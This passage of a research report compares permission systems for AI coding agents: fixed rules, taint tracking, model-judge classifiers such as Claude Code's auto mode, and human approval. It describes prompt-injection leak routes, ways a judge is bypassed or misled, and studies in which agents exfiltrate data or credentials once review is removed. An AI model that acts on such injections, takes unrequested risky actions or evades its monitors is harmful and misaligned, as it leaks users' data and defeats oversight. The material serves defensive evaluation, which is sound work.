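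Auto mode's classifier can compare a call with earlier ones. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier checks the assignment and later reviews everything the second agent did. But edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, so a harmful series of actions can begin with steps it never assessed. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an outside stress test found an 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests, and that many risky changes bypassed the classifier because they were file edits.

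### Whether agents foresee consequences themselves

A separate judge would be less necessary if agents reliably anticipated the effects of their own actions. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, tested this in 20 models. They took 157 records of agents at work, stopped each one at a risky decision and asked the model for its next thought and action. They also created variations that changed one feature of the situation at a time, for a total of 1,249 test items. Six of these features affect the risk:

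- how harmful the direct result is;
- how many people or systems the action affects;
- how vulnerable they are;
- how much else depends on them;
- whether anyone can review or stop the action first;
- whether anyone can undo it.

In one variation, the user still asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight, but the computer is running an intensive-care monitor instead of video-editing software. The command is the same, so the agent has to recognise the danger from the likely effect of the shutdown.

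When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, the leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases. When there was none and the agent had to stop, ask or suggest something else, the rate was 27% to 40%. The general open-weight models outside the leading group acted unsafely in 12% to 22% of cases when there was a safe way and 58% to 83% when there was none.

Removing the chance for review had a particularly large effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original situation, 45 became unsafe. In one example, models that had held back from sending customers' data to an outsider sent the same data once the user had approved sharing in advance and become unavailable. Auto mode's classifier made a similar mistake when it detected a danger but gave too much weight to apparent consent.

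In tests by Shang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, acted unsafely about half the time even when its reasoning described the future harm. This supports having separate software that can stop an action, since the agent's own reasoning may not prevent it. But the tests used models as agents, so the results do not show how well the same models would judge another agent's actions.

### Misleading a judge

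A prompt injection that reaches an agent can also mislead a judge that reads the same text. Anthropic's main defence is to withhold that text from the classifier that acts as judge. A separate program scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. To succeed, an injection usually has to get past the scan, mislead the agent and produce a tool call that the classifier rates as both safe and consistent with the user's request.

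This defence depends on the user's messages really coming from the user, which was not the case in SearchLeak. Delegation causes a related problem because the second agent receives its assignment as a user message, so auto mode checks the assignment before that agent starts.

Claude Code also ignores trust settings stored in a project's own folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise approve its own actions.

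In a two-week test described in Anthropic's August report, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context about its environment. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

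Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use. The improvement on unseen attacks is still encouraging because it suggests Anthropic did more than block the examples Apollo had shared.

Caldwell and colleagues did not test whether attackers could manipulate their judges. A longer history may include tool results with text written to deceive the judge, so they treat the benefit of showing it more history as an upper limit.

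### Inconsistent answers

Unlike a fixed rule, a model judge may give different answers to the same case. Yang notes that DeepSeek-V3's provider does not guarantee identical results even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination of judge and context once, so small differences between combinations may be due to chance. Anthropic does not report how much auto mode's answers vary.

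Sometimes a judge gives no usable answer. Caldwell and colleagues excluded 1,398 of the 195,880 decisions they requested from their results for this reason. A permission system, however, must still handle the tool call. Claude Code blocks the call if the classifier gives no verdict, while AgentTrust refers it for review. Both choices are cautious, but they interrupt harmless work whenever the judge is unavailable.

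Using several judges can reveal which decisions are uncertain. Shang and colleagues compared the verdicts of five models with those of human reviewers on whether actions were safe. The models' majority verdict matched the human verdict 78.6% of the time overall, and 97.4% of the time when all five models agreed. A permission system could therefore act on unanimous verdicts and ask a person about the rest. However, unanimous cases are probably easier to begin with, and each decision would require several model calls.

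Anthropic recommends fixed rules for actions that must never run. These rules block a call before it reaches the classifier. They also help organisations that manage many developers, because an exception that a developer adds to auto mode can override the organisation's soft blocks but not a fixed rule in its managed settings.

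## Comparing the three approaches and human approval

Four of the published leaks are useful for comparing the approaches because the data escaped by a different route in each: the Teams message that Copilot Cowork sent its user, the Bing image in SearchLeak, the saved document in ReLeak, and Claude Cowork's upload to the attacker's Anthropic account.

### What each approach would have to know

The researchers tested only the vendors' existing protections, and the table's second column gives those results. The other columns are inferences from the published descriptions. Nobody appears to have tested a taint tracker or a model judge on these actions, or asked people to approve them.

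| Action | Protection that failed (tested) | Fixed rule (inferred) | Taint tracking (inferred) | Model judge (inferred) | Person (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the user with remote images | An approval step that skipped messages to oneself | Which image servers are safe | That the links open private files and the image server will receive them | The full message, and that Teams loads images | Where the images come from, and what loading them sends |
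| Image from a permitted service | A list of permitted image sites | That Bing fetches outside addresses | That data sent to Bing can reach other servers | The answer before it appears, and how Bing handles images | How Bing handles images, before the answer appears |
| Saved document processed later | Defences against injected instructions | That other software opens links in new files | That saving a file can send data out | The file's contents, and what other software does with them | That other software will open the link |
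| Upload under another account | A list of permitted sites | Which account the key belongs to | That the key came from an untrusted file | Whose key it is | That the key is not the user's own |

Most of the entries for the first three leaks concern what another program does with the data. A model judge may have learned about Bing's image search in training, but probably not about Microsoft's background software. A user would know about either only by chance.

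In the Claude Cowork attack, the key came from the malicious skill. If the designers had marked the skill as untrusted, a tracker with integrity labels could have stopped the upload without identifying the key's owner. A judge like auto mode's classifier would have received the command containing the key, but not the file the key came from. It might still have blocked the upload because the user never asked for one.

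*How we contain Claude across products* describes the fixed rule Anthropic used to correct the flaw. A program inside Cowork's virtual machine now checks every request to Anthropic and rejects any that lacks the session's token, a temporary key. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. Anthropic now treats permission to contact a site as permission to use everything the site can do. The token rule is simple, but Anthropic wrote it only after outside researchers had shown what it needed to cover.

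### Defences tested on the same benchmark

The clearest published comparison is between rules and taint tracking. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for Progent, in which a model writes rules for each task and ordinary software enforces them, and for CaMeL, which uses taint tracking. Both were tested on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. Progent completed 60.8% of the ordinary tasks and let 3.8% of the attacks succeed. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29.9% of the ordinary tasks.

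*AutoDojo* (2026) gives similar results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Progent completed 57.9% of ordinary tasks and CaMeL 28.1%. Attacks generated for the test succeeded 3.6% of the time against Progent and 0.3% against CaMeL. Within each study, the two defences faced the same tasks and attacks, so the comparisons are reasonably fair. But both studies used AgentDojo's tasks, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the defences compare on other kinds of work. AgentDojo also simulates its email and chat services, so it would not reveal a leak that starts when a real mail program displays a message.

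Results from different studies are much harder to compare, even when they name the same defence:

- In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), the researchers wrote CaMeL's policies themselves and set trust labels for individual fields in each tool result.
- In *MetaPI* (2026), CaMeL ran without a security policy, so it blocked no tool calls. All its protection came from planning before the agent read any outside text.
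- In *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL had its original policies but ran on small language models.

*CapLite* notes that another defence, DRIFT, required brackets around each tool call. Small models often left them out, and the agent then ran no tools. An agent that does nothing is safe from prompt injection, so a formatting problem could look like a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

Old test cases may no longer distinguish between defences. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack from an existing set succeeded, even against an undefended agent, because the agent used a recent model. On newly written cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL. The rate was 7.5% for both a trained classifier and PromptArmor, a method that uses a language model to remove injected instructions and shares its name with the security company. All these percentages are multiples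 of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's lead may amount to two attacks. The difference in usefulness is more convincing, at 27.5% for CaMeL and 90% for the PromptArmor method. However, the PromptArmor method screens what the agent reads, so its results may not apply to a model judge, which rates what the agent is about to do.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared systems that rate actions. Their own system, Caper, runs each shell command in a sandbox with no network access and records what changes. A language model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep or undo the changes.

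The comparison used 682 coding tasks from the SABER benchmark and 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran code that deleted or overwrote the user's files. Each of those 102 tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code.

| System | What it relies on | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, hidden harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
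| CARE | Rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Rules and a model judge | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | Observed effects and a model judge | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a GLM model as the agent, so these are not results for auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. They also ran Caper inside Claude Code with the same two models, which is a closer comparison. Harmful outcomes on the hidden-harm tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

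Another of their experiments tested whether information about a command's effects improves approval decisions. When the approving model had only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the matching safe tasks. Asking a model to predict the command's effects reduced harm to 3.9% but left false alarms unchanged. Observed effects reduced harm less, to 7.8%, but let the approving model recognise the harmless cases, and false alarms fell to 1.0%.

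Caper covers shell commands and can observe only what happens inside its sandbox while a command runs, so it would not detect Teams loading an image hours later. For the first three leaks in the comparison, a permission system would still have to rely on prediction.

### People as reviewers

For its August 2026 report on auto mode, Anthropic measured how well people review commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment made for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

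The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers caught only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than auto mode alone. If the mistakes of testers and auto mode had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

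Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain a change to its default settings. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the decline over time comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic does not say what determined when the command appeared. The study also gives no false-alarm rates, and a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's low false-alarm rate in March suggests that it did not get its high score this way.

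For leaks through messages, the main limitation is that the danger was visible in the commands themselves. The Copilot Cowork message was addressed to the user and looked like a summary of her week. The study did not test people or the classifier on anything like it, so the classifier's large advantage may not hold for such messages.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment, but people who chose auto mode may have differed from those who did not, or used it for different work.

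Many developers also say they often approve agent actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often did this for at least one type of action. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers most often skipped close review for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), which is also the type of action most likely to send data out.

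Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any sign that awareness helped.

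### What an approval prompt has to show

Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents, so they do not approve everything automatically. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can judge, whereas a permission request may show only a command. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, so the gap does not prove that clearer permission requests would help them catch more harm.

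The survey offers some support for showing concrete changes. Developers who inspected diffs, which list exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. These four included reading secrets and running destructive commands, but not internet access. However, careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely. A diff of a self-addressed message would also show only the message, not its downstream effects.

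To judge the Copilot Cowork message, the user needed to know that opening it would give a server outside her company links to her files. She could have made a good decision with that information even if she had never heard of remote images.

A permission system can describe only the effects it has identified, so a better approval prompt requires the same information as a better rule. If the system detects that an image will send private links to a stranger, it can usually remove the image without asking the user. Asking is more useful when the effect is clear but the user's wishes are not, as when a file she is sharing with her accountant includes salaries.

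The approval prompt also has to appear before the action takes effect. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a flaw in the AI assistant of Notion, a program for writing and sharing documents. Notion saved the assistant's edits before the user approved them, so data could leak even if she then rejected the edits. Notion has since fixed this.

Some users cannot judge the action they are asked to approve, even if they read it carefully. Anthropic originally relied on approval in Claude Code because most of its users were developers who could read shell commands. It decided that Cowork's users should not have to read them, and put the agent in a virtual machine with fixed limits. Limits can replace many approvals even for developers. A sandbox that let Claude Code write only inside the project and denied network access by default cut permission prompts by 84%.

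### Errors, costs and upkeep

The approaches tend to fail in different ways. CaMeL's low completion rates suggest that taint trackers often block too much, while people in Anthropic's study approved too much. A model judge's mistakes are less regular than those of a fixed rule, which makes the same mistake every time.

Rules are by far the fastest to run. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) timed the layers of an open-source permission system and found that its rules took less than a millisecond, while a typical decision by its model judge took about two seconds. Caper's typical decision took just over three seconds. Comparing labels is fast, but trackers such as FIDES and FlowSeal also call models to process the data. A person is slowest and may not be available, so Fokou's system refuses a request if nobody answers within five minutes.

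Rules and labels are easier to audit than a judge's verdicts, which can vary from run to run. Claude Code does keep a list of recent refusals with the name of the rule behind each, according to Anthropic's settings reference. Leaks that a system allowed are harder to find, since the log may show only a successful request that the agent had permission to make. Only 20% of the developers in the survey said they logged or audited agent actions.

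Every approach needs upkeep. Taler advises security teams to check their lists of permitted sites for any that fetch other web addresses on request. Claude Code can draft auto mode's descriptions of trusted places from a project's files and recent commands, which is easier than writing a formal policy. Mistakes can still be serious, though. An administrator who writes a new list of hard blocks and forgets to include the defaults removes the built-in rule against exfiltration.

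Models can depend heavily on familiar wording, so they may handle new situations less well than expected. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports a test of ten other defences on AgentDojo. Detectors that recognised standard injection phrases often missed instructions that looked like part of a normal workflow.

A judge can also fail when the dangerous request comes from the user. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending login credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A judge that checks whether an action matches the user's request would have had little basis for blocking this. A rule against contacting unknown servers would have blocked it even if no one had recognised the deception.

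### Combining the approaches

Claude Code combines rules with a model judge, and Anthropic specifies the order:

1. Deny rules block an action, and ask rules send it to the user.
2. Narrow allow rules let familiar commands run.
3. The classifier judges most of what remains.

Because ask rules come first, a company can require a person's approval even for actions the classifier would allow. Putting allow rules before the classifier saves time, but a rule that permits a familiar command may also permit it with a destructive option the rule's author never considered, without the classifier checking it. Copilot Cowork's exemption for self-addressed messages had a similar weakness. Claude Code has a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay.

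Ask rules have gaps too, because they match the text of a command. A rule that requires approval before the agent publishes code can miss the same command written slightly differently. Anthropic suggests that anyone who needs a firmer limit add a separate check of the whole command.

Fokou's Parallax combines more methods. It labels sensitive data and checks each proposed action in up to four tiers: fixed rules, a pattern checker with a trained classifier, a language model, and a person. Checking stops at the first tier that can settle the action. To test the system, Fokou bypassed the agent and sent tool calls directly to the permission system, as if an attacker had already taken full control of the agent.

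| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

The settings differ in how they use the trained classifier. By default, seven types of action skip it and go to the language model, including sending email, making web requests and writing files. The classifier was trained on examples of prompt injection, not agent actions, and it mistook many ordinary emails and files for attacks. It caused 14 of the 18 false alarms in the stricter setting. Accepting that many false alarms to stop three more attacks would make sense only where a single leak would be extremely harmful.

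The default result is probably optimistic. Even with no false alarms in 50 actions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. Fokou also added rules and 17 new patterns after early tests revealed gaps, so the system was partly fitted to the kinds of attack it was then tested on.

Parallax's language model receives only the proposed action and its contents, not the user's request, which makes it harder to manipulate but leaves it unable to check the action against what the user asked for. One of the three attacks it missed was a web request to a plausible-looking address. The judges that Caldwell and colleagues tested missed nearly every violation without the user's request, so this design could do much worse on actions that are harmful only because the user did not want them.

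The human tier was tested the least. Only 4 of the 12 cases designed for it reached that stage, and the test software supplied the right answer each time, so these tests did not measure human judgment. In Anthropic's study, testers approved about six of every seven dangerous commands.
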